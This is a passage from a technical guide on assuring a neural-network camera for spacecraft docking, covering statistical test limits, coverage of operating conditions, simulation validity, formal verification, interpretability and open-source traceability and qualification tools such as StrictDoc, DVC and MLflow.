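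By the same arithmetic, the rangefinder must catch 299 dangerous errors out of 299 to demonstrate that it catches 99% of them. A network that errs in 1 approach in 100 would take about 29,900 random approaches to produce that many errors, nearly the number needed to demonstrate a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 directly. Dividing the risk between two instruments therefore saves testing only if the team can produce the network's errors on purpose, by concentrating tests on the conditions where it does worst. The team then has to weight the results by how often each condition would cause errors in orbit.

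### Why testing cannot reach aviation's limit

For large aircraft, the usual limit on a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft. A change to the software would restart the count.

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a stricter limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for the first failure in testing. It was 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

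They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to keep fixing faults and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding just the last fault before reaching the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to run several separately written versions and let them vote. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but nobody can show that they do. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Assuming independence would then give a failure rate of about 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence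 predicts. The same doubt about independence applies to two networks that check each other.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by considering what an observer can predict from past operation without failure. Someone who knows nothing else about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. The observer needs other reasons to trust the system to expect much better odds.

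Passengers already fly on software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Regulators accept it because its requirements are readable, its code has been reviewed, and trace links connect the two. This evidence is weaker for a trained network, so a developer who wants to use one at DAL A has neither enough test hours nor the usual substitute for them. This is a strong argument for designs in which the network's errors cannot be catastrophic.

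The docking camera is much easier to test because dockings are rare and the limit on its failure rate is less strict. Simulating 29,956 approaches at flight speed would take one computer 208 days, or ten computers three weeks.

### Showing that the tests cover the operating conditions

A random sample estimates how often the network fails, but it can miss rare conditions. A team looks for those gaps by dividing the operating conditions into cells and checking that each cell contains a test. For the docking camera, 6 distance bands, 9 ranges of Sun angle, 3 backgrounds and 12 orientations make 1,944 cells. Each new factor multiplies the total, so adding three levels of dirt on the lens would raise it to 5,832, and then adding four exposure settings would raise it to 23,328.

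EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but does not specify how complete the coverage must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for engineers at this point:

1. Combine parameters that describe the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain.
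2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether physics or only data reveals the relation.
3. Use those relations to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide what remains into cells, with smaller cells where a parameter matters more to safety.
5. List the cells that contain no test, write new tests for them, and repeat until none is empty.

Their worked example is VerticalCAS, the vertical part of the collision-avoidance research described earlier. It has five parameters: the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 divisions), each aircraft's vertical speed (32 each), the seconds until the aircraft are closest (60), and the previous advice to the pilot (9). Combining these divisions gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

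They then applied two constraints. The first removed cells where the altitude gap was too large to close in the time left, given a maximum climb or descent rate of 3,200 feet a minute. The second removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. The group's existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier work, covered only 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Before this step the data had covered 6,455 cells, so more than two-thirds of the cells that the earlier simulations reached were irrelevant under these constraints.

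The list of empty cells is the most useful product of the method, but some of the reductions are open to challenge. Most of the shrinkage, from 55 million to 192,000, came from dropping two parameters, not from physics, so the evidence covers only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because the network's advice could bring them back together. If it wrongly told a descending pilot to climb back towards an aircraft above, a harmless encounter would become dangerous, and the tests would not cover it. The docking team should remove a combination only if it would be harmless for every possible network output.

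Stefani and colleagues say that a cell counts as covered once it has been tested, whether or not the model behaves correctly there. One approach in a cell shows almost nothing about the failure rate there. Each docking approach passes through all six distance bands, so 324 approaches could cover the 1,944 cells. But it would take 96,876 approaches to show that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100 for each of the 324 combinations of Sun angle, background and orientation separately. A realistic plan has one set of tests for coverage and another, drawn at random, for the failure rate.

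### When simulated images count as evidence

Nearly all of these approaches have to be simulated, and SMC-S-012 requires the developer to validate its test environment first. For a vision network, the developer should compare the network's errors on real and rendered images, which matters much more than whether the images look alike to a person.

The docking team could photograph a full-size model of the satellite on its image rig, using a lamp as the Sun, and record the exact positions and lighting. It would then render the same scenes and run the network on both the photographs and the renderings. If the network's typical error in glare were 40 cm on the photographs and 15 cm on the renderings, the team could not use the renderings with glare as evidence that the network meets the safety requirement. Renderings in soft light might still be acceptable, so the team should judge each condition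 separately.

Simulation also cannot reveal errors caused by effects that the renderer leaves out, however many runs the team makes. Suppose the renderer omits a reflection inside the lens that occurs in 1 docking in 500 and always makes the network err. The true error rate is then at least 1 in 500, even after a million clean simulations. The team would need about 1,500 real approaches to have a 95% chance of meeting the effect at least once. It can have far fewer than that, so it needs people who know the lens and the satellite's surfaces to give physical reasons for believing that the renderer includes everything important.

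Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on the rig, so it is worth investigating even if the simulator is imperfect. A successful simulation is meaningful evidence only if the simulator is faithful.

According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on a public dataset of runway images, studies of landing aircraft by camera typically use proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe their operating conditions in detail. The paper's dataset draws on two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery. Using several sources makes it easier to notice when a network has learned the look of one renderer, although all of them could still lack the same visual effect.

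### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, the team adds controlled amounts of blur, noise, glare or dirt to images and measures how severe the change must be before the network makes a dangerous error. The team then compares that severity with the worst it expects in orbit. It can also use a program to search for the most harmful small change, as attackers do.

For the docking camera, each disturbance should last through a whole sequence of images, because the requirement limits persistent errors. Even a thorough search may miss a harmful disturbance, so finding none does not prove that none exists.

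### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. For the docking camera, the property might be that the estimate changes by less than 10 cm if no pixel in a given image changes by more than 1 brightness level out of 255.

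There are far too many such images to test, so the program calculates ranges instead. If one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The program carries such ranges through every layer to the output. The ranges tend to be too wide because simple range arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. For example, a number between 0.4 and 0.5 minus itself is 0, but the arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.1. Better tools keep track of some of these relations. If the final range is still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases and try again, until they reach a proof, a counterexample or the time limit.

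Sources differ on how large a network these tools can handle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit at a few thousand neurons because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. That limit is about right for methods that guarantee a definite answer, but methods that may return "unknown" can handle much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list problems for networks ranging from a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Some of the classifier problems involve changing a single pixel, and others involve changing all 150,528 input values.

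The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the type of network and the size of the allowed change, as well as the size of the network. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image recognition, have only two or three layers and classify small pictures with about 60% accuracy. Each pixel may change by 1 part in 255, and the competing team that proposed these problems describes transformers as challenging to verify.

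The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, a reminder that verifiers can have bugs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, so a property proved with almost no margin may fail on the flight computer. The docking team should therefore leave some margin in its proofs, such as the 1 cm it already reserves for differences between the trained and installed networks.

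A more basic problem is that pixel noise is a poor model of what happens in flight. When a camera turns slightly, a pixel on the edge of a solar panel can go from white to black. A limit of 1 brightness level on the noise excludes that change, but a limit loose enough to include it also admits countless meaningless images, so no network would pass. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) therefore model the camera's movement directly. They derive a formula for each pixel's brightness as the camera shifts or turns, enclose it between straight-line bounds, and pass those bounds to a verifier.

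They tried this on a network that decides whether a runway is visible. The method certified only 16% of test images against shifts of up to 10 cm, and 1% against rotations of up to 1°. Nobody had trained the network to resist such movements, and it may still handle the uncertified images correctly, since the proof can be inconclusive. But the docking camera moves 10 cm in about three seconds, so a proof for shifts that small would cover very little of an approach.

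The method assumes a flat scene, such as a runway or a road sign, unless the camera only rotates in place. A satellite has depth, so Durand and colleagues' formula would cover small rotations of the docking camera but not its movement towards the target.

Another approach in the competition is to add a second network that generates images, and prove something about the pair. In one set of problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks that the first network recovers nearly the same distance from the image. This is close to what the docking team wants to prove, but the images are at most 64 pixels wide, and the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

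### What EASA's MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project to test methods of this kind on aviation problems. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarised the project in May 2024 for a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project worked on transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. EASA had already said it would use the results to complete its suggested ways of meeting its objectives.

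**Generalisation.** EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse a network may do on new data than on the data it learned from. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise limits for moderately sized networks, but for deep networks the results were inconclusive. The simplest such formula shows why. With N training images and M networks that training could possibly have produced, the gap in error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most:

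√((ln M + 3) / 2N)

A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each could take 2^416,000 different forms. With 36 million training examples, the formula limits the gap to about 6 percentage points. With 10 million weights and 200,000 images, it gives a limit of 2,350 percentage points, but the gap can never exceed 100, so this limit is useless. More refined formulas count fewer possibilities but have the same problem.

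Testing on held-out data avoids the problem. The 3/n rule does not depend on the network's size, because the team fixes one network before looking at the test approaches. A developer who cannot meet EASA's objective with a training formula should offer this calculation instead, with records showing that nobody used the test data to choose the network.

The project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. No tool it tested could isolate even some of them, and every method needed expert interpretation. Measuring completeness directly would require knowing the full range of what the camera might see, which is what the data are supposed to show. In practice, a claim of completeness depends on the written operating conditions and on whether people thought of the right ones.

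**Robustness.** Most properties that the available methods could prove held only in small regions around particular inputs, although some problems with few inputs were exceptions. The project recommends combining proofs with statistical tests, which sample widely but cannot exclude a rare failure. This is sensible advice, but even proofs around a thousand images leave the space between those images unproved.

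### Looking inside a landing network

Interpretability research studies the values inside the network, whereas the tests so far consider only its inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies interpretability methods to a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway, using the second version of the LARD dataset.

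The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, and combining eight of them is usually enough to approximate a patch. They then compared how often each pattern appeared in the dataset's four image sources. They called a pattern content if it was about equally common in all four, assuming it represented the runway, and style if it was concentrated in one or two. They split the patterns at the median, so half are content by definition. The examples they show look right, with threshold markings and tarmac edges among the content patterns and rendering artefacts among the style patterns.

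About 82% of the weight behind the network's output fell on content patterns. An assessor should be careful with this number. A second network, not pretrained on general photographs, scored a statistically indistinguishable 80%, yet its typical error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot explain this difference in error. The calculation may also favour content patterns, because patterns that appear often count for more in the score and are probably more likely to appear evenly across sources. Repeating the calculation with random output weights would give a baseline.

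The definition of content has a more serious weakness for the docking camera. If the Earth's brightness varied with distance in every image source, a pattern that detected it would appear evenly in all of them and count as content. The researchers give a similar example, in which all four sources share clear skies. Their method can show that the network relies on the look of one simulator, but not that it relies on a misleading cue that all the simulators share.

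They also built a runtime check that looks for 34 of the 512 patterns and rejects the image if too few are present. Given one picture with a runway and one without, the check ranked the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. This is a good result, but the task was easy because the pictures without a runway showed none of its four corners. A safety case would need results for pictures in which the runway is visible but the network misplaces it.

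An assessor can use such a study mainly to decide what to test. If a pattern inside the docking network responds to the Earth, the team can change the Earth's brightness in a set of images, leave the satellite unchanged, and measure how far the estimates move. That experiment shows directly whether the network relies on the background, and someone who had seen only the test scores might never have thought to run it.

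### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 299 clean approaches, drawn at random | The network errs dangerously in fewer than 1 in 100 approaches under these conditions, with 95% confidence | The same rate in other conditions, or after retraining |
| 6,000 correct images from one approach | The network handled that approach | A low error rate per docking |
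| At least one test in every cell | Nobody overlooked a listed combination of conditions | The network is reliable in each cell, or the list is complete |
| Simulated approaches, with errors matched to real images | The failure rate in conditions where the match holds | Safety against effects missing from the renderer |
| Robustness tests | The network tolerates these disturbances at these strengths | No harmful disturbance exists |
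| Formal proof | No input in a precisely defined set violates the property, if the verifier is correct and rounding is within the margin | Good behaviour outside that set |
| Generalisation formula | A limit on the gap between training and new data, for small networks with plenty of data | A useful limit for a deep network, or for data of a different kind |
| Interpretability study | The network relies on certain internal patterns, which the team can then test | The patterns are the right ones, or the error rate is low |

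## Doing it with open-source tools: what exists and what is missing

The docking team now has requirements, 200,000 labelled images, dozens of training runs, a safety argument and a growing number of test results, and it has to keep them connected for as long as the spacecraft flies. Open-source tools can handle nearly all of these separately, but the tools are poorly connected to each other. None of the well-known ones links a requirement to the images that engineers collected for it, and few come with evidence that would let a customer trust their output without checking it.

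### Requirements and trace links

Most free requirements tools keep requirements as text files beside the source code, under a version control system such as Git, which records who changed which line and when. Doorstop stores each requirement or test case in its own file, checks the links between them and publishes the result as a document. According to pellico's *Safety-Critical Tool Submission*, OpenFastTrace reports which parts of a specification nobody has implemented and which parts of a product are obsolete. Developers still maintain both tools. depscope's *doorstop* lists version 3.1 of Doorstop, and MvnRepository dates OpenFastTrace 4.4.0 to May 2026.

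StrictDoc probably suits the docking team best. According to StrictDoc's *Development Plan* (2026), it has been able to link requirements to individual functions in C and Python since late 2024, starting from either the requirement or the code. Later releases added code coverage reports and the ability to read requirements written inside source files. The manual, StrictDoc (2026), gives its licence as Apache 2, which allows commercial use. Teams can define their own kinds of entry, so a data requirement or a design decision can have its own fields. StrictDoc also reads and writes ReqIF, a common exchange format for requirements, which helps if the customer uses a commercial tool.

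Three other tools suit particular situations:

- **Sphinx-Needs** adds requirements and test cases to documentation written in Sphinx, a popular documentation generator.
- **BASIL** has a web interface, user permissions and its own test infrastructure. Pellecchia (2026), in *BASIL*, says that it can link to snippets of a document, which is useful when the customer's specification is a long text that the team cannot edit.
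- **Eclipse Capra** creates links between files that belong to other tools. A demonstration in Eclipse Foundation's *Traceability Management Using Eclipse Capra for Safety and Security Assessments* connected a safety claim to a hazard in a spreadsheet, then to a requirement, a component model and a piece of running software.

The qualification project for RTEMS, an open-source operating system that flies on spacecraft, found that no existing requirements tool met its needs, so it wrote its own in Python. One of the project's recorded complaints about Doorstop is that a file may contain several requirements, such as a minimum and a maximum, with no way to identify each one. The project probably decided to write its own tool before most of the StrictDoc features described above existed, but a team should still try a tool on 20 of its own requirements before committing 400 to it.

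The free edition of GitLab or a similar system is enough for reviews and problem reports. The team can open a review for each proposed change to a text file and record each discrepancy as a numbered issue with whatever fields it wants, such as Sun angle and severity. These systems show reviewers which lines of a text file changed, but that doesn't help them check 6,200 corrected distance labels. For those, the team needs a script that draws a random sample of images and records the reviewer's verdict on each.

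### Image sets, training runs and weights

DVC (Data Version Control) tracks versions of files too large for Git. It computes a checksum for every file in a folder, writes the checksums to a list, and puts the checksum of that list in a small text file that Git can track. The list's checksum is almost exactly the identifier the trace chain needs for a dataset version. DVC uses MD5, which reliably catches accidental changes, but an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. A team that worries about tampering should also record SHA-256 checksums.

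With a few extra lines in the training script, MLflow saves each run's settings, scores and resulting weights under a run number. The script also has to record DVC's checksum for the dataset, because otherwise nothing connects the run to its images. The simplest safeguard is a script that exits before training if the dataset has changed since its last recorded version. MLflow also lets users delete runs, which could hide failed attempts, so the team should restrict that permission or copy the run list to Git every night.

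StrictDoc and DVC can meet at the small text file. A data requirement from the docking camera's trace chain would look roughly like this:

```
[REQUIREMENT]
UID: DR-31
TITLE: Glare at close range
STATEMENT: The training set shall contain at least 4,000 images
  taken between 2 m and 5 m with the Sun within 30 degrees
  of the camera's line of sight.
RELATIONS:
- TYPE: Parent
  VALUE: SR-7
- TYPE: File
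  VALUE: data/DS-14.dvc
```

The last line points to the whole dataset, although only 4,350 of its 200,000 images relate to glare. Aravantinos and Diehl warned against links this general. For a more specific link, the team needs to write its own script that reads the list of images and their tags, counts the images for each data requirement, and compares the count with the minimum. If the script saves the result as JUnit XML, a common format for software test results, StrictDoc can show it beside the requirement. DR-31 would then change from "passed" to "failed" if somebody removed 400 of the glare images. The script can't check whether the tags are right, so a person still has to open some of the images.

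No tool in *Awesome Safety-Critical AI*, a list of tools and papers, records which instrument measured each label or when a technician last calibrated it. A table in Git is enough, with one row per image and columns for the instrument, its last calibration date and the approach the image came from. If a distance meter were knocked out of calibration, the team could then find every affected label with one query. The list names several free programs that check such tables against rules, including pandera and Great Expectations. One rule might be that every distance lies between 2 m and 20 m, and another that no approach appears in both the training set and the test set.

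Test images need a different policy because there are so many. The 299 simulated approaches used to demonstrate a 1 in 100 limit contain about 1.8 million images, or 1.8 terabytes at 1 megabyte each. The network's estimates for all of them would fit in about 14 megabytes. The team can keep every estimate, along with the renderer's version and the settings for each scene, and keep images only for approaches where something went wrong and for a random sample of the rest. It should first confirm that the renderer produces the same image every time from the same settings, which is not guaranteed on graphics processors.

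### Safety arguments that notice changed evidence

gsn2x turns a text file of claims, strategies and evidence into a GSN diagram and reports mistakes such as a reference to a claim that doesn't exist. The docking camera's draft argument would need only light editing to become such a file. Because the file is text, Git records each change to it. But the diagram would look the same the day after somebody replaced the network, even though most of the evidence under it would then be out of date.

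Doorstop offers a partial remedy by storing a fingerprint of the parent item with each link. When the parent's text changes, it marks the link as suspect until someone reviews it. The Trustable Software Framework, an Eclipse project, applies a similar idea to whole arguments. Its users write claims as text files, connect them to evidence, and score each claim by combining automated checks with people's estimates. The software is young, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Release Notes* list version 0.4.1.

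Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was unconvinced by a talk on the framework. *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering* (Chambers, 2025) reproduces his message, in which he wrote that the talk gave little explanation of why the new approach would be safe enough. He wanted to know which parts of assurance it provides, which it doesn't, and what it assumes. The criticism seems fair. The framework is a good way to keep claims and evidence together, but a score of 0.9 for "the rangefinder catches dangerous errors" is much less informative than the number of errors in the test and how many the rangefinder caught.

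Another option is RACK, a database from GE's research laboratory that holds evidence from many tools in one structure, so an assessor can search for requirements that have no passing test. Its developers wrote that structure in SADL, a language that resembles plain English. Each tool needs its own import program, so RACK makes more sense for a large programme with many suppliers than for one camera.

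The docking team can get most of the benefit with gsn2x and another short script. For each piece of evidence, the argument file would list the checksums of everything the evidence depends on. A nightly job would compare them with the current files and list the evidence that is out of date. If W-53 replaced W-52, the rangefinder test should be on that list, but it would appear only if somebody had recorded that it depends on W-52. A person would still have to decide whether each claim holds.

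### Robustness checks, proofs, flight code and monitors

Researchers openly develop most methods for testing neural networks, so free tools are strongest here. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox searches for small image changes that mislead a network. PyTorchFI, also on the *Awesome Safety-Critical AI* list, injects faults into a running network. This is particularly relevant in space, where radiation can flip single bits in memory. In 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would make the distance estimate meaningless, while flipping the lowest bit would change almost nothing. By injecting a few thousand random flips, the team can estimate what share matter and decide how often the flight computer should compare the weights with their checksum. PyTorchFI works on the network in its training software, so the team should repeat some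 of the injections on the duplicate flight computer.

To prove properties of a network, Marabou gives definite answers for fairly small networks, while α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to calculate bounds for much larger ones and has repeatedly won the annual verification competition. Both read networks in ONNX format, so checking the same property with both is an easy way to guard against a bug in either. For some problems, Marabou can also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

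Engineers can review the C code that ACETONE generates as they would any other C code. The team should check the licence of ACETONE's templates, because a code generator copies template text into its output, and the terms might then apply to flight software. The step before ACETONE is less reliable because ONNX's definitions have gaps. A Linux Foundation working group aims to close them with a safety-related profile for ONNX. Until the profile is ready and tools follow it, the team has to write down its own rules for rounding and overflow.

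Open-source tools support simple runtime monitors well. NASA's Copilot turns a short description of a condition into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. The docking team could use it to reject sudden jumps in the distance, or to stop the approach when the network and the rangefinder have disagreed on more than 100 of the last 200 images. Monitors that recognise unfamiliar images are harder to implement. Free research libraries exist for them, but most run in Python and would need the same conversion and testing as the network.

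### How much of the trace chain the tools cover

The table shows how far these tools support the links that the docking camera needs. "Standard" marks the links that SMC-S-012 already requires, "tailoring" marks those in the proposed change to clause 4.2.3, and "chain" marks further links that the team needs to trace an error.

| Trace pair | Origin | Free tools | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
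| System requirement and software requirement | Standard | StrictDoc, Doorstop, OpenFastTrace | Covered |
| Derived requirement and recorded design decision | Standard | StrictDoc, with a custom entry type | Covered |
| Software unit and source files, for ordinary code | Standard | StrictDoc | Covered |
| Software unit and source files, for the network | Standard | StrictDoc gives one link to one weights file | Partly covered |
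| Requirement and test result, for ordinary code | Standard | StrictDoc with JUnit XML | Covered |
| Requirement and test result, for the network | Standard | The same, but "passed" omits the number of trials and earlier attempts | Partly covered |
| Safety requirement and data requirement | Tailoring | StrictDoc | Covered |
| Data requirement and the images that meet it | Tailoring | None; needs a script | Missing |
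| Image set and training run | Tailoring | DVC and MLflow, if the script records the checksum | Partly covered |
| Training run and weights | Tailoring | MLflow | Covered |
| Label and measuring instrument | Chain | None; needs a table | Missing |
| Weights and flight program | Chain | Build scripts, with hand edits to the ONNX file recorded separately | Partly covered |
| Safety claim and current evidence | Chain | gsn2x, Trustable Software Framework | Partly covered |

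Most of the gaps are where the data come in. They are not technically difficult to close, since two scripts and a table would cover most of them. But each team that writes its own scripts also has to test, maintain and explain them to the customer, and the next team will probably start from scratch.

Templates are another gap. StrictDoc's *User Guide* mentions a growing collection for standards such as DO-178C and the European space software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, but there seems to be none for SMC-S-012. A team can build one from the outline of the Software Development Plan in SMC-S-012. For other documents, it can start from the 22 public document descriptions that accompanied MIL-STD-498, an earlier standard from which SMC-S-012 descends, but none of them has a place for a dataset. For a safety case, the team can use the published one for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian detector, as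 a model.

### Why open-source projects fit the standards poorly

Open-source projects usually start with code, whereas safety standards are written for developers who start with requirements and answer to a customer. Ahmann (2026) lists further mismatches in *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems*. A company that uses the software has little influence over its maintainers, cannot easily send them on training, and may have nobody to hold liable. Ahmann chairs the technical steering committee of ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project that looks for ways to use Linux where failures can hurt people.

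Volunteers also lack a financial incentive to follow safety standards. Les Chambers, a systems engineer with decades of experience, argues that standards improved safety largely because they came attached to large contracts, and a company that skipped the required work might not get paid. When someone does produce the safety documents for an open-source product, Ahmann notes, they are often sold commercially or available only to paying members. Ahmann names one exception, the Ferrocene compiler for the Rust programming language, whose code and safety documents are all open.

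Wide use does not prove that open-source software is safe, although some people make this argument for Linux, which runs in countless devices. Ahmann points out that the automotive standard's "proven in use" route requires evidence about the same item in a comparable safety context, while Linux installations differ in version, settings, drivers and hardware. The same objection applies to PyTorch and OpenCV, the most widely used free library for image processing. Somebody among their millions of users has probably noticed the common bugs, but few of those users would notice a 1 cm error in a distance.

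Some projects have found ways around the problem. Zephyr, a small operating system, planned for certification early, traces its requirements in StrictDoc and intends to certify only a subset of its code. ThreadX, another small operating system, was already certified when it became open source. ThreadX's approach is easier for users, but the project still has to fit volunteers' contributions into an established process and pay for the next certificate.

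ELISA proposes adding requirements to existing Linux kernel code. Its template puts short tags in the source code next to the function they describe, and longer text can go in a separate file. At a workshop in Munich in November 2025, ELISA (2025) showed a proof of concept in which StrictDoc traced such requirements through a fragment of the kernel. StrictDoc already had most of the necessary features, and its developers added others. This shows that the format works, but finding people to write requirements for millions of lines of existing code is much harder. Writing requirements from the code is also risky, because a requirement that merely describes what a function does will specify its bugs as correct behavior.

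SPDX is a standard format for a software bill of materials, which lists all the parts in a piece of software. The proposed safety profile would add safety documents to that list. Pappler (2025) argues in *SPDX FuSa Status* that each plan, requirement and test report is part of the release, just as each screw and microcontroller is. Pappler says that these documents are currently spread across many systems, that traceability breaks between those systems, and that companies exchange much of the information in spreadsheets.

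Pappler proposes new kinds of record for requirements, tasks, verification and evidence, with standard links between them such as "has requirement", "has test" and "has evidence". Each agent, meaning the person or tool that did the work, would also have a record that includes its qualifications. A supplier that trained the docking network could deliver all of this in one file, which the spacecraft maker could load to trace a system requirement down to the supplier's test report. SPDX 3.0 can already record which datasets developers used to train and test a model, so adding the proposed records could cover most of the docking camera's chain.

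In May 2025, however, the verification and evidence records were still open for suggestions. The proposed values for a result included passed, partially passed, skipped and failed. These would not show whether a network had completed 299 clean approaches or 30, so the team would still have to attach a report with the number of trials. The profile was planned for SPDX 3.1, and a team should check what the released version contains before promising a customer anything in that format.

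### What an outside assessment of Apollo found

Apollo is an open-source driving system led by the Chinese company Baidu. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assessed the part of Apollo 7.0 that perceives the car's surroundings. The researchers limited the assessment to driving on a 3.4 km stretch of the A270 motorway in the Netherlands and described the operating conditions.

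They then worked down from the hazards, much as the docking team did. A hazard analysis and risk assessment gave them safety goals for the whole car. They used fault trees, which show how component failures combine to cause a larger one, to translate these into goals for each component. The component goals led to 58 safety requirements, some for traditional software and some specific to machine learning. For each requirement, they listed design choices that would satisfy it and looked for one of them in Apollo's code and documents.

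Apollo met 38 of the 58 requirements at the design level. It met all the requirements for traditional software but failed 20 of those specific to machine learning, which was most of them. The trace table above shows the same pattern, with tools that work well for ordinary code but have gaps in handling data.

The score of 38 out of 58 doesn't measure how safe Apollo is, because "at the design level" means only that the researchers found a suitable design decision, which might still work badly on the road. A failure could also mean that Apollo's developers had taken a suitable measure without publishing it, especially for training data. The total also depends on how the researchers divided up the requirements. The study is still useful as a demonstration of method, because outsiders could repeat each step and dispute each verdict, which they couldn't do for a closed system without its owner's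 permission.

### Which tools need qualification

A tool must be qualified when it replaces or automates a required step and nobody independently checks its output. In civil aviation, DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, sets five levels of rigour for this. A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator, can introduce an error, so it needs a higher level than a test tool that can only fail to detect one. SMC-S-012 has no such scale, but its requirement to validate the test environment leads to much the same work.

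Eclipse S-CORE's *doc as code* is a rare public example of an open-source project examining its own documentation tools. S-CORE is a software platform for cars that uses Sphinx-Needs. S-CORE's developers asked, for each function of the toolchain, what could go wrong and whether anyone would notice. For example, wrong statistics could lead to a false statement of compliance. The developers judged spot checks were not enough to catch this, proposed a second, different program to generate the statistics, and concluded that the toolchain needs qualification.

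If the trace report for 400 requirements is wrong about 8 of them, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a two-thirds chance of missing all 8. The docking team could instead write a small independent program that reads the same files and lists every requirement without a test. The team could also delete ten links on purpose and see whether StrictDoc reports all ten.

StrictDoc's maintainers are trying to reduce this work for their users. *Automatic generation of StrictDoc's qualification data package* (stanislaw, 2025) proposes bundling the tool's requirements, test results and coverage into one package for each release. Two of the ten tasks had been ticked off in spring 2025, and the July 2026 development plan still lists full traceability of StrictDoc's own artefacts as a goal. The discussion describes several obstacles: the unit tests had to cover only 60% of the code, other tests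 covered more but nobody had combined the figures, and a few of the roughly 250 browser tests sometimes failed for no good reason.

Even a finished package would not qualify the tool for every user. In the same discussion, engineers from gaitQ, which makes medical devices, explained that they must show that a tool suits their own intended use, which may differ from other companies'. They planned to map their requirements to StrictDoc's, rely on its published tests, and review the package again at every new version. Similarly, the RTEMS project's package covers a minimal profile of the operating system on certain processors, and users must show that they stay within it.

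PyTorch and OpenCV have no comparable public package for aerospace use, and one seems unlikely soon because both libraries are large and change quickly. The docking team should therefore avoid needing one by keeping both libraries off the flight computer. ACETONE's C code replaces PyTorch there, and the team can write the two or three image operations it needs, such as cropping and scaling, as ordinary code under SMC-S-012. It should use the same code during training, because libraries scale images slightly differently and a network trained with one version may give shifted estimates with another.

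On the ground, the amount of trust that a tool needs depends on what else would reveal a fault in it:

| Tool and use | Possible fault | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, for training | Poor weights | The final tests, which don't depend on how training went |
| PyTorch, for most simulated dockings | Estimates that differ from the flight computer's | Comparison with the duplicate flight computer on the same images |
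| OpenCV, for working out the true distance in rig photographs | Wrong labels | A second instrument that doesn't use OpenCV |
| Scoring script | Dangerous errors that nobody counts | A second script by another person; made-up results with known answers |
| ACETONE and the compiler | Flight code that computes something else | Code review; comparison of outputs |
| Marabou or α,β-CROWN | A false proof | A second verifier; a proof checker |
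| DVC | The wrong version of an image | Checksums from a separate program |

The scoring script is the easiest tool to overlook because it may be only 200 lines long, but it determines whether the network passes. If it compared distances in metres with a limit in centimetres, an overestimate of 2 m would count as 2 against a limit of 50, and every approach would pass. The training software is far larger but matters less, because tests of the finished network would catch most of the errors it could introduce.

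### A workable toolchain for the docking camera

The team could put the pieces together as follows:

1. Git and a self-hosted GitLab hold the requirements, code, image lists and safety argument, along with the reviews and discrepancy reports.
2. StrictDoc links the safety requirements to data requirements, design decisions, code and tests.
3. DVC identifies each version of the images and labels. A script counts the images for each data requirement and checks that no approach is in two sets.
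4. MLflow logs every training run as it starts, with the dataset's checksum.
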